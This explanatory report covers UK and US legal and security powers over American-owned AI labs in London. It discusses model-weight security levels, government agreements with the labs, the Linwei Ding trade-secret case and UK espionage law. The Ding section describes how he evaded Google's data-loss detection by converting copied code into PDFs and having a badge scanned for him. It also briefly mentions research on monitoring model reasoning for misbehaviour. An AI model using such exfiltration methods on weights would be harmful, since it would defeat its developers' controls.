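# UK and US security powers over American-owned AI labs in London

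## The London labs and who has a say over their security

Several American companies that build advanced AI models do part of the work in London. Google DeepMind, the largest of these operations, has its headquarters in the city and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company in California. OpenAI and Anthropic, the San Francisco developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have smaller research teams there, as do Microsoft and Meta. The research is valuable and much of it is easy to copy, so access has to be controlled. The parent company makes most of the day-to-day decisions about who may see the research, which computers may hold it and what checks staff must pass. The UK government also has a claim to decide because the people and offices are in London, as does the US government because the owners, and often the technology, are American.

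In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users in allied countries lost access without warning until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). The white paper it announces, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, describes the UK as strong in research but with little frontier development of its own. American-owned companies do much of the frontier work that does take place in Britain.

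### The American developers in London

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its AI research team in California. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, develops Gemini, Google's main family of models. It was still headquartered in London in December 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*).

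Control of the lab has since moved to California. In the summer of 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running the lab and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to Mountain View within the previous year, took over running the lab and Gemini day to day, and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) gives two competing accounts of why Hassabis stepped back, but whichever is right, the person in charge of Gemini now works in California.

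DeepMind employed around 2,000 people in the UK in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Reports of a union campaign at the lab give lower numbers, probably because they count only the people whom the unions would represent. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a WIRED article, gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200 London employees. Google also plans to buy 6 Pancras Square in King's Cross, the district where it has had offices since 2016, according to *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* (Alessi, 2026).

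OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in February 2026, according to City AM, when the company said it would make the city its largest research hub outside the United States. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* put its whole London staff at around 200, including engineers, customer support, policy and sales. The new office will hold 544. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, credited the London researchers with a key role in the programming agent Codex and the model GPT-5.2, and said the hub would "own key components" of the company's frontier research, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*.

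Anthropic had more than 200 people in London in April 2026, 60 of them AI researchers, and was taking an office with room for 800, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). Microsoft announced a London AI hub in 2024 under Jordan Hoffmann, a former DeepMind researcher. Meta has done AI research in the city since at least 2018, when, then called Facebook, it hired the team of the London start-up Bloomsbury AI. Reliable current headcounts for the Microsoft and Meta teams are hard to find.

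### The legal companies behind Google DeepMind

A government has to address an order to a person or a company, but "Google DeepMind" is a business unit. The British company at its centre is DeepMind Technologies Limited. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, an entry in the UK company register, lists DeepMind Holdings Limited, also an English company, as holding at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint and remove directors. Google LLC, an American company, is further up the ownership chain, and Alphabet is at the top.

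DeepMind Technologies had revenue of £1,325 million in 2024, all of it from other Alphabet companies for research and development, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year. It had no branches outside the UK. Google LLC has promised in writing to keep it solvent for at least another year. Its two directors in 2024 were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of whom is one of the lab's well-known scientists. The directors leave operational decisions to management, which passes information on research collaborations and compliance to Alphabet's board.

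The same directors state that other Alphabet companies, which they do not name, directly employ the whole workforce. The previous year's accounts, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), show that group companies charged DeepMind Technologies £826 million for staff and related costs in 2023. Google UK Limited, which provides marketing and research services to the group, may be the employer, but its *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* does not mention DeepMind. An order addressed to DeepMind Technologies would reach the company that sells the research, but perhaps not the company that can discipline or dismiss the people who do it.

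The accounts also don't show who owns the models. DeepMind Technologies records research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so no model appears among its assets. A company paid to do research for others usually hands over the rights to the results. That would give the American side of the group the rights to the models, but only the contracts between the companies could confirm this.

### Model weights and where they are

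The most valuable thing in such a lab is the file containing an AI model's weights. A current AI model is a very large mathematical function, and the weights are its adjustable numbers. They start out close to random. During training, the developer feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialised chips. The final weights contain nearly everything the training produced. Anyone who copies them, knows the model's design and has enough chips can run the model without paying for the training.

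Copying a model costs much less money than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive that anyone can buy.

A state might want such a file because it would save years of work and a great deal of money. A thief can also retrain a stolen model to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and can run it where the developer cannot monitor or cut off its use. Security agencies' most immediate worry is hacking. The University of Surrey cites a March 2026 finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the best public models could carry out over half of the steps in a simulated break-in to a company's network, for about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models could barely begin one. Models have improved a good deal since March 2026.

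Model weights and researchers' knowledge are both targets. Researchers know how a model's design works, which training methods failed and what the next model will look like. They carry that knowledge wherever they go, and a rival who has it can build a similar model without stealing any files.

A lab can design a model in one place, train it in another and store its weights in several others. A researcher in King's Cross can write the training code, start the run on chips in an American data centre and study the results remotely, without the weights ever entering Britain. The company can later copy the finished weights to data centres in a dozen countries to give customers quick answers.

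DeepMind's accounts suggest that most of its heavy computing happens outside its own premises. At the end of 2023, DeepMind Technologies owned equipment and furniture worth £284,000, far less than one large cluster of AI chips costs. In 2024 it used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy, including heating, an average of about 840 kilowatts. That is enough to run and cool several hundred modern AI chips, while developers train leading models on tens of thousands. The computers must belong to other parts of Google, in the United States or elsewhere. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, in 2025, so it could hold weights in Britain. DeepMind's staff, with their knowledge and access, are certainly in London.

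### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state's power to make rules is wider than its power to enforce them. The classic statement of this comes from the *Lotus* case of 1927, which concerned Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but has wide freedom to apply its own laws to conduct abroad. Lawyers still argue about how wide that freedom is, and most now expect a state to show a real link with the conduct. Four kinds of link matter for a London lab.

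Territory is the most secure basis for legal authority. Everyone who works in King's Cross is subject to UK law there, whatever their nationality and whoever owns the building. For example, in November 2026 two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a UK government body, for a ballot of DeepMind staff, some of whom object to military uses of their work. According to Bot Mutiny, the company would have to respect the result. It makes no difference that Alphabet is American. Territory also gives the United States authority, since American law governs any server in an American data centre, even when someone in London is using it.

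A state can regulate its citizens abroad on the basis of nationality, so Congress can regulate what an American engineer does in London. Companies also have a nationality, normally that of the country where they were formed. DeepMind Technologies was formed in the UK, so it is British by that test, even though its owner is American.

Ownership is a more disputed basis for jurisdiction. The United States has sometimes applied its rules to foreign companies because Americans own or control them, and other governments, including Britain's, have objected. But the US government can often get the same result without claiming authority over the foreign company, by ordering the American parent to instruct its subsidiary.

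The fourth link is the American origin of an item, which has no close equivalent in most other legal systems. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, an American item stays under US control after it leaves the country. If a company in London passes it on to someone in a third country, US law may also require a licence for that transfer. Origin is usually easy to establish for a chip, but it is much less obvious for a model that a team in London designed with a team in California and then trained in an American data centre.

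A French researcher in King's Cross might work remotely on model weights stored in Oregon. The UK can regulate the researcher and the office. The US can regulate the server and Alphabet, and perhaps the technology that passes between the server and the researcher, but it has no claim on the researcher by nationality. Enforcement depends on what each government can physically reach. British police can search the office, and a British court can punish anyone there who disobeys its orders. Neither can seize the server in Oregon, and an order to produce the weights would work only if someone in London had access to them. US officials cannot search the office without British permission, but they have less need to, because they can fine Alphabet or prosecute its executives, and Alphabet can close the researcher's account from California within minutes.

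That last step requires no law, because the parent company controls the accounts and computers, employs the staff through its subsidiaries, and writes Google's internal security rules. Google UK's directors state that Alphabet's code of conduct covers all the group's employees, contractors and temporary staff. A parent can set stricter rules than either government requires, but it cannot lawfully instruct its London staff to break UK law.

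### The public bodies

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for AI in the UK government. The prime minister then split its work among other departments. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI) moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July. A new AI Taskforce there directs overall strategy. The Investment Security Unit, which examines company takeovers for risks to national security, went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

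The Cabinet Office still led on AI in October, when it published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has a seat at the cabinet table and said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had over a hundred technical experts. AISI's home page has continued to list it under its former department.

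Six bodies come up repeatedly in dealings between the labs and the two governments. Of these, only the Bureau of Industry and Security can give a private company a binding order.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK, Cabinet Office | Tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers |
| National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) | UK, part of MI5 | Advises organisations on guarding people, buildings and information against spying, theft and sabotage |
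| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | UK, part of GCHQ | Advises on the security of computer systems and helps with serious cyber incidents |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | US, Commerce Department | Runs the EAR, grants or refuses export licences and penalises breaches |
| National Cyber Director | US, White House | Advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates the agencies that carry it out |
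| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US, Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement with developers and works on technical standards |

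## Google's security program and its 2025 agreement with the UK government

Alphabet's rules apply to the London lab through ownership, employment contracts and the computer systems its researchers use. Alphabet can replace the directors of DeepMind Technologies through its chain of subsidiaries, and would soon do so if they refused to adopt a group security policy.

Employment contracts bind individual researchers, and Alphabet can dismiss them for a serious breach of its code of conduct. But a dismissal in London must be fair under English employment law, and UK data protection law limits how closely an employer may monitor its staff. Alphabet's background checks and monitoring of work laptops must comply with these laws.

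In practice, the shared computer systems probably matter most. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the lab's published policy on severe risks from its models, relies on Google's common security infrastructure and describes no separate defences for DeepMind. Since the 2010s, Google's BeyondCorp system has based employees' access on their identity and device rather than the office network they connect from, so researchers in King's Cross and Mountain View with the same permissions can open the same files.

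Permissions also determine who can reach the model weights. Google's policy lists controls on accounts and access, and stronger protection for the interfaces through which staff use unreleased weights. Such an interface can let a researcher run a model, measure its behaviour or continue its training on Google's servers without downloading the weights. An administrator in any office can widen or withdraw these permissions, so a new access rule can take effect in London without a decision by the directors of the British company.

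### The security levels

Google published version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. It was the fourth edition in 23 months and still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, Google's term for the points at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Google tests each new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company, and sets an alert threshold slightly below each level to leave time to prepare before a model reaches it.

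For each of these capabilities, Google recommends a security level for the weights. The levels come from RAND, an American research institute, which grades defences by the attackers they should stop. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, and Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and Level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of specific measures. Google has also added Level 2+, which extends Level 2 to protect against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers.

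| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Level 2+ | A theft could do great damage, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause severe harm | Level 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences could limit the damage |
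| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm | Level 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Level 4 | A thief with enough chips could quickly reach far greater capabilities |

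Level 2+ may include teams that look for insider threats, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers. Level 3 may add measures to stop any one person acting alone from accessing the weights. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security. The word "may" is Google's, and the company does not commit to any particular measure. Still, the policy has become stricter since the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which called only for Level 2 for the first three capabilities in the table.

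Google's reasoning about models that could help with cyber attacks is the most relevant to a government. The company accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but still recommends protection designed for weaker attackers because it thinks higher security would slow innovation too much. A British minister could reasonably judge this trade-off differently, because much of the harm from slower research would fall on Google, while a state that stole the model could use it against British hospitals and power companies.

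The recommendations also leave Google considerable discretion. It can accept a lower level of security if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google states that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, but outsiders have little way to check this.

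Google itself judges whether a model has reached a threshold. In October 2026, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts were becoming automated. Based on that finding, the model has not triggered Level 3.

All five thresholds depend on what a model can do, and they are the same for London as for Google's other offices. Google defines internal deployment as use by its employees, without distinguishing between offices.

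### Who decides

Under the framework, Google releases a model that has reached a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify, finds the remaining risk acceptable. Version 2.0, from February 2025, was more specific. It assigned approval of response plans to bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Judging by their names, the first two belong to the lab and the third to the parent company. Google joined the names with "and/or", so even that version did not specify which body would make the final decision.

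In version 3.1's new governance section, Google describes its responsibilities as clearly defined and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but names no one. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Google also decides when to tell a government about a dangerous model. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities". It does not specify whether those authorities are British, American or both for a model developed partly in London.

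A dispute over military use of Google's AI gives some evidence of where the company makes large decisions. According to press reports, Google signed an agreement in April 2026 that lets the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for any lawful government purpose. More than 600 employees had signed a letter to Pichai in California opposing classified AI contracts. A research scientist who left DeepMind over the deal has described trying to stop it through Hassabis. By the scientist's account, Hassabis passed a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight to two senior policy staff, who never evaluated it, and Google signed within the month.

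That is one participant's account, and it cannot show what Hassabis told Pichai in private. It fits the formal position, in which the head of the lab can advise but Google makes the contract. Hassabis has also helped change group policy. He co-wrote the February 2025 announcement in which Google dropped its earlier pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

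OpenAI and Anthropic also keep the final decision at the top of the American company. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates its models, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), and a board committee can reverse a decision. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American AI evaluation group METR, quotes an edition of Anthropic's policy that ties stronger safeguards to a model's capabilities, much as Google's does. OpenAI's policy is broadly similar. Neither company appears to have published a separate security standard for its London office.

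In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group on AI risk, credited Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* with commitments to outside audits, but urged the company to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its policy. The institute found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and clear decision authority. It also linked the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. The UK has no equivalent law, so a British minister who thinks Google has fallen short of its own policy can complain but cannot enforce it.

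### The memorandum of December 2025

The UK government's main public agreement with Google DeepMind is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, published on 11 December 2025. Much of it concerns public services and science, including a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum and early access to Google's research tools for British scientists. A shorter part covers AI security.

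The parties to the agreement are the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which is labelled "Google DeepMind" in the text. The British company, DeepMind Technologies, is not a party. Liz Kendall signed as Secretary of State and Hassabis as chief executive of Google DeepMind.

This choice has a practical advantage for the UK. Google LLC is higher up in the group and probably controls the models and the computers, so it can deliver the access it promises. DeepMind Technologies might have had to ask its parent for permission. But Google LLC is an American company, so the US government can directly order it to do something else.

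The memorandum lasts 36 months from the last signature, so it should run until about the end of 2028. It is voluntary and not legally binding, so the government could not sue on it if Google stopped cooperating. It does not affect any binding agreement that the two sides have made or may make later.

Google agrees to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. Neither side defines the phrase, which could mean access before the public, access before other testers, or simply a faster reply to requests. The memorandum does not specify how many days before a release AISI gets access, whether AISI may test a model with its safeguards removed (often the best way to find out what it can do), or whether access extends to models that Google uses only internally. When the White House told American developers in September 2026 to stop sharing their newest models with British testers,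 the memorandum gave AISI no way to insist on access.

The security terms mostly concern what AI might do to the rest of society. Google and the government plan to exchange information on the capabilities of new models, signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. They also plan to do joint research and to work on using AI to find and fix threats to the country's computer networks. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research agreement at the same time, with shared data and joint publications. Its first subjects were AI's effect on the economy and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

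None of this obliges Google to protect its own models. The memorandum sets no minimum security standard for weights, does not mention staff vetting, and gives the NCSC and NPSA no right to inspect the London offices. It also does not require Google to report a theft or attempted theft to the government, or to disclose where it stores the weights. Confidential agreements may cover some of these matters.

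The government's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are looser still, so on paper Google gave AISI the strongest promise of the three. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed that February, provides for continued research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. In it, the two sides plan to work together to understand and reduce security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Both documents are expressly non-binding and have no fixed duration. Neither commits the company to providing access to its models or securing their weights.

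### The theft by Linwei Ding

The best public evidence of how Google's controls work against an insider comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Ding worked in California on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential information about them.

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of that information to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published in January 2026. The pages described the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and a custom network card that moves data inside its supercomputers. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model. He told investors he could build his own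 AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, from March 2024, sets out the original charges against Ding. Prosecutors alleged that he copied text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google had software to detect confidential data leaving its network, but he evaded it, presumably because the new PDFs no longer looked like the originals.

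Google's other checks worked no better, according to prosecutors. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building in the United States, which made it look as though he was at work when he was in China. The previous winter he had spent almost five months in China and attended investor meetings for a start-up that had offered him the post of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company without Google's knowledge. His employment agreement and the code of conduct he signed on joining forbade what he was doing, but Google could use them against him only after it found out.

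A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting him of espionage because the evidence did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The trade secret convictions stand for now. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

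The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for about a year. A trained spy with the same access might well have done better. The case is weaker evidence about Google's security today, because it all happened before the company published the first edition of its framework in May 2024. Level 2+, which includes insider-risk teams and background checks, dates only from April 2026. Google has not published enough to show whether those measures would have caught the thief.

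Ding's case also falls partly outside the framework, whose security levels apply to model weights. The secrets in the case were chip designs and software. Google protects such material under its general security rules, which the public cannot compare with RAND's levels. Much of what a London researcher knows also falls outside the framework and under those general rules.

Alphabet's internal rules would apply to a similar theft in King's Cross, but the FBI could not simply arrest the thief there. Google would have to rely on the British police and the UK's criminal law on stolen secrets, or the United States would have to seek extradition.

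### Whether the labs could stop a hostile state

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, made a broader criticism in October 2026, telling The Guardian that the AI companies' defences were too weak to stop a hostile country from taking their models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeated his statement and included no reply from any of the companies.

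Irving did not single out Google or describe a particular weakness, so his statement is an expert's judgement, not an audit finding. But he is well placed to judge, and other evidence supports his view. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts the leading companies' security at roughly RAND's Level 3, which is enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not attackers with greater resources.

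Google's own policy is consistent with this. It recommends Level 4, the first level meant to withstand routine operations by leading state agencies, only for a model that can fully automate Google's AI research teams. It does not recommend Level 5 for any model. The protection it recommends for most dangerous models, including those that could greatly help with cyber attacks, is therefore not meant to stop a determined state. Google may do more than it publishes, but if it aimed to stop the best state hackers today, it would be going well beyond its own recommendations.

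Google gives two reasons for holding back on stronger security: it slows research, and one company's precautions achieve little if a thief can steal a similar model from a competitor. The second is a good argument for common rules, which governments could impose but no single company can. The day after Butcher's article, the AI minister, Narayan, was due to tell the labs in London that they must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves.

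## UK security advice and the National Security Act 2023

The UK's security advisers, NPSA and the NCSC, cannot order a private company to follow their advice. In its published FAQ, NPSA describes their joint work as "holistic protective security advice" and mentions no power to inspect or penalise a company.

The laws behind NPSA and the NCSC support this reading. The Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5, NPSA's parent agency, the job of protecting national security, including against espionage and sabotage, but no power to direct how private firms protect themselves. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets GCHQ, which runs the NCSC, give "advice and assistance" on protecting information to organisations outside government when it thinks fit. Both agencies can obtain warrants to collect intelligence, but such a warrant does not oblige a suspect's employer to vet its staff.

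In 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for AI developers that cover the theft of model weights and attempts to reconstruct a model by sending it large numbers of queries. A lab does not have to follow any of this advice. The trade magazine Professional Security's *Review of 2023* described NPSA's work as advice that businesses can ignore when budgets are tight. A lab still has good reason to listen, because MI5 may know which of its researchers a foreign intelligence service has approached. Ministers have proposed binding cyber duties for some companies, but these would not make NPSA's advice legally binding.

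When a firm takes on classified government work, the contract typically requires staff who handle secret material to pass government vetting, and the premises that hold it to have official clearance. These duties cover only that work, so a lab with one secret contract could run the rest of its research under its own rules.

### Stealing secrets for a foreign power

The National Security Act 2023 replaced Britain's early twentieth-century spying laws, and its main offences took effect on 20 December 2023. Two of its offences apply particularly well to the theft of an AI model.

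Section 2 makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without authority on behalf of a foreign power. A trade secret is information that experts in the field do not generally have, that would lose value if they did, and that its holder could reasonably be expected to protect. Unreleased weights easily meet all three conditions, though they stop being secret once a company publishes them. Much of what researchers know about training methods would also qualify, since the government's *Explanatory Notes* to the Act extend "potential value" to ideas at an early stage of development.

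The accused must know, or have enough information that they ought to know, that they lack authority. The *Explanatory Notes* give the example of someone who breaks the terms of their employment by keeping information after leaving. The company's contracts and access permissions largely determine who has authority, so the company has considerable influence over what counts as a crime. For the same reason, section 2 does not apply if Google LLC is entitled to decide who may have a model and agrees to hand it over, even if British ministers object.

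The section 1 offence covers "protected information" and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Information qualifies if access to it is restricted to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, or if it is reasonable to expect that it would be. The accused must also act for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to those interests. The courts have treated the UK's interests as whatever state policy objectives the government sets.

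Model weights might qualify as protected information under the Act. Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation, says in his review of the Act that the information needs no government marking and that anyone can impose the restriction, including a scientist working on a process with military uses. But Google restricts access to its weights largely for commercial reasons. Prosecutors would have to show that it also meant to protect the UK, or that a reasonable person would expect access to that particular model to be restricted for that purpose. The argument would be much stronger for a model that can break into power companies' networks than for one that makes videos. Hall expects prosecutions only where there is some objective risk to the UK.

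### The foreign power condition

Both offences require a link to a foreign power, which can be a government, one of its agencies, a regional authority or a governing party. The definition covers allies as well as hostile states. The link exists if the foreign power instigates, directs or funds the theft, or collaborates in it, and the thief knows this or ought to know it.

The required link to a foreign power also exists if the thief intends to benefit one, even if that power knows nothing about the plan. Prosecutors do not have to identify which power. An engineer who copies weights to sell to whichever government pays most could therefore commit the offence before contacting any of them.

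The Act's trade secrets offence does not apply if a researcher takes weights to a private competitor with no state behind it and does not intend to help a state. Hall notes that the government deliberately left state-owned companies out of the Act's definition of a foreign power, although a foreign state can act through a company. English law has no general offence of stealing trade secrets. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), which concerned a student who had obtained an exam paper in advance, the court held that confidential information is not property that can be stolen. Prosecutors would have to use other offences, such as unauthorised computer access or fraud by abuse of position, and the company could sue.

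The National Security (State Threats) Act, passed in July 2026, makes the foreign link easier to prove in some cases. It lets the Home Secretary designate bodies involved in threats from foreign powers, and makes it a crime to support or assist them or to take benefits from them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Prosecutors no longer have to prove a designated body's connection to a foreign state in each case, as the law firm Gherson explains in *The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 explained*. The first three designations were Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Islamic Movement of Companions of the Right and Russia's GRU Volunteer Corps. A front company set up to buy stolen AI research would need its own designation before prosecutors could rely on this rule.

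### No duty to guard the weights

None of these offences requires a lab to protect itself. Section 2 would cover Google's secrets even if Google left them unguarded, because the definition includes information that one would expect to be protected, "whether or not" it actually is.

The Act's closest provision to a security duty is section 3, which covers assisting a foreign intelligence service. A person can commit this offence without intending to help, if they knew or ought to have known that their conduct was likely to give the service material help with its activities in the UK, or with activities abroad that harm the UK. "Conduct" includes failing to act, and companies can commit the offence as well as individuals. In theory, prosecutors could charge a lab that knew spies were copying its weights and did nothing. It would be very hard to apply the offence to ordinary weak security, and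 a conviction would still not give other labs a standard to follow.

Hall is concerned that section 3 is too broad. One of his examples is an AI researcher who believes in open collaboration and publishes new code that is likely to help a foreign service hack computers in Britain. The researcher might never have dealt with a foreign official. Whether this would be a crime depends on how courts interpret "likely" and "materially", and on prosecutors' restraint.

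### Prohibited places

The Act gives extra protection to "prohibited places", such as military bases and intelligence agency buildings. A private building, or part of one, also counts if someone uses it to develop weapons or other capabilities for British or foreign armed forces. If a team in King's Cross built a system specifically for the Pentagon, its floor might already be a prohibited place. General research that the Pentagon later found useful probably would not make it one.

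Ministers can declare other sites prohibited places under section 8. The Secretary of State must reasonably consider this necessary to protect the safety or interests of the UK, taking into account what the site is for and what information and technology it holds. The regulations can name a building or describe a type of building, and either House of Parliament can annul them. According to Hall, ministers have already used the power for civil nuclear sites and for the Counter Terrorism Operations Centre in west London. An AI lab or a data centre holding valuable weights could plausibly meet the test.

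Designation would increase the penalties for intruders. Anyone who entered, approached or photographed the site for a purpose harmful to the UK, or gained access to it electronically for such a purpose, could face 14 years in prison. Unauthorised entry without such a purpose could bring up to six months. Police could also order people to leave. Google would still decide whom to let in, how carefully to check them and what they could open. Ministers cannot designate a server in Oregon, because the power over land and buildings covers only the UK and its two military base areas in Cyprus.

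### A theft in London and Singapore

Suppose a French researcher who lives in London agrees to supply a foreign government with an unreleased Google model. Google LLC owns the weights and stores them in Oregon. The researcher then copies half of the files while sitting at a desk in King's Cross.

That is a trade secrets offence, even though the owner and the server are American. Hall gives two similar examples in which the thief's presence in the UK is enough. A foreign agent in the UK commits the offence by stealing trade secrets from a foreign company based in London, or by hacking a foreign company in Paris from a computer in London.

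The researcher then flies to Singapore and copies the remaining files from a hotel room. For conduct wholly outside the UK, section 2 applies only if a "UK person" possesses or controls the trade secret. The term covers British nationals, anyone who lives in the UK, and companies and unincorporated associations formed under UK law. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a UK person, but Google LLC is not.

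American ownership could therefore matter in Singapore, but only indirectly, because the test is possession or control. Prosecutors would look for a copy on the British company's computers, or for administrators living in London who could decide who opened the files. The defence would reply that Google LLC ran the server and could block the whole London office from using it.

Prosecutors might also argue that the researcher satisfies the condition personally, as someone who lives in London, and so is a UK person, and who possesses the weights as soon as the download finishes. The wording of the Act might allow this. But Hall takes the condition to mean that the thief must obtain the secret *from* a UK person. His reading is more natural, since otherwise a Londoner who stole any company's secrets anywhere would automatically satisfy the condition.

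In practice this gap is fairly narrow. The offence covers keeping a trade secret as well as copying one, so a researcher who flew home with the Singapore files would commit it on arrival. The gap matters most when the thief does everything abroad and stays there. Even then, section 1 could apply if the weights were protected information, since it has no UK person condition. Section 3 could apply if the buyer was an intelligence service and the theft harmed the UK, because it covers conduct abroad by UK persons, and the researcher is one.

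### The same theft under American law

The United States would rely mainly on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, the law used against Linwei Ding. Under the Act, economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison when the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Stealing trade secrets for anyone else's economic benefit is a separate offence, with a maximum of ten years. This second offence does not require a link to a foreign state, so the United States can prosecute a theft for a private competitor even when Britain's National Security Act does not cover it.

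American law also gives companies more reason to protect their secrets, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The standard is loose and courts apply it after the theft, but a company that ignored it could lose the law's protection.

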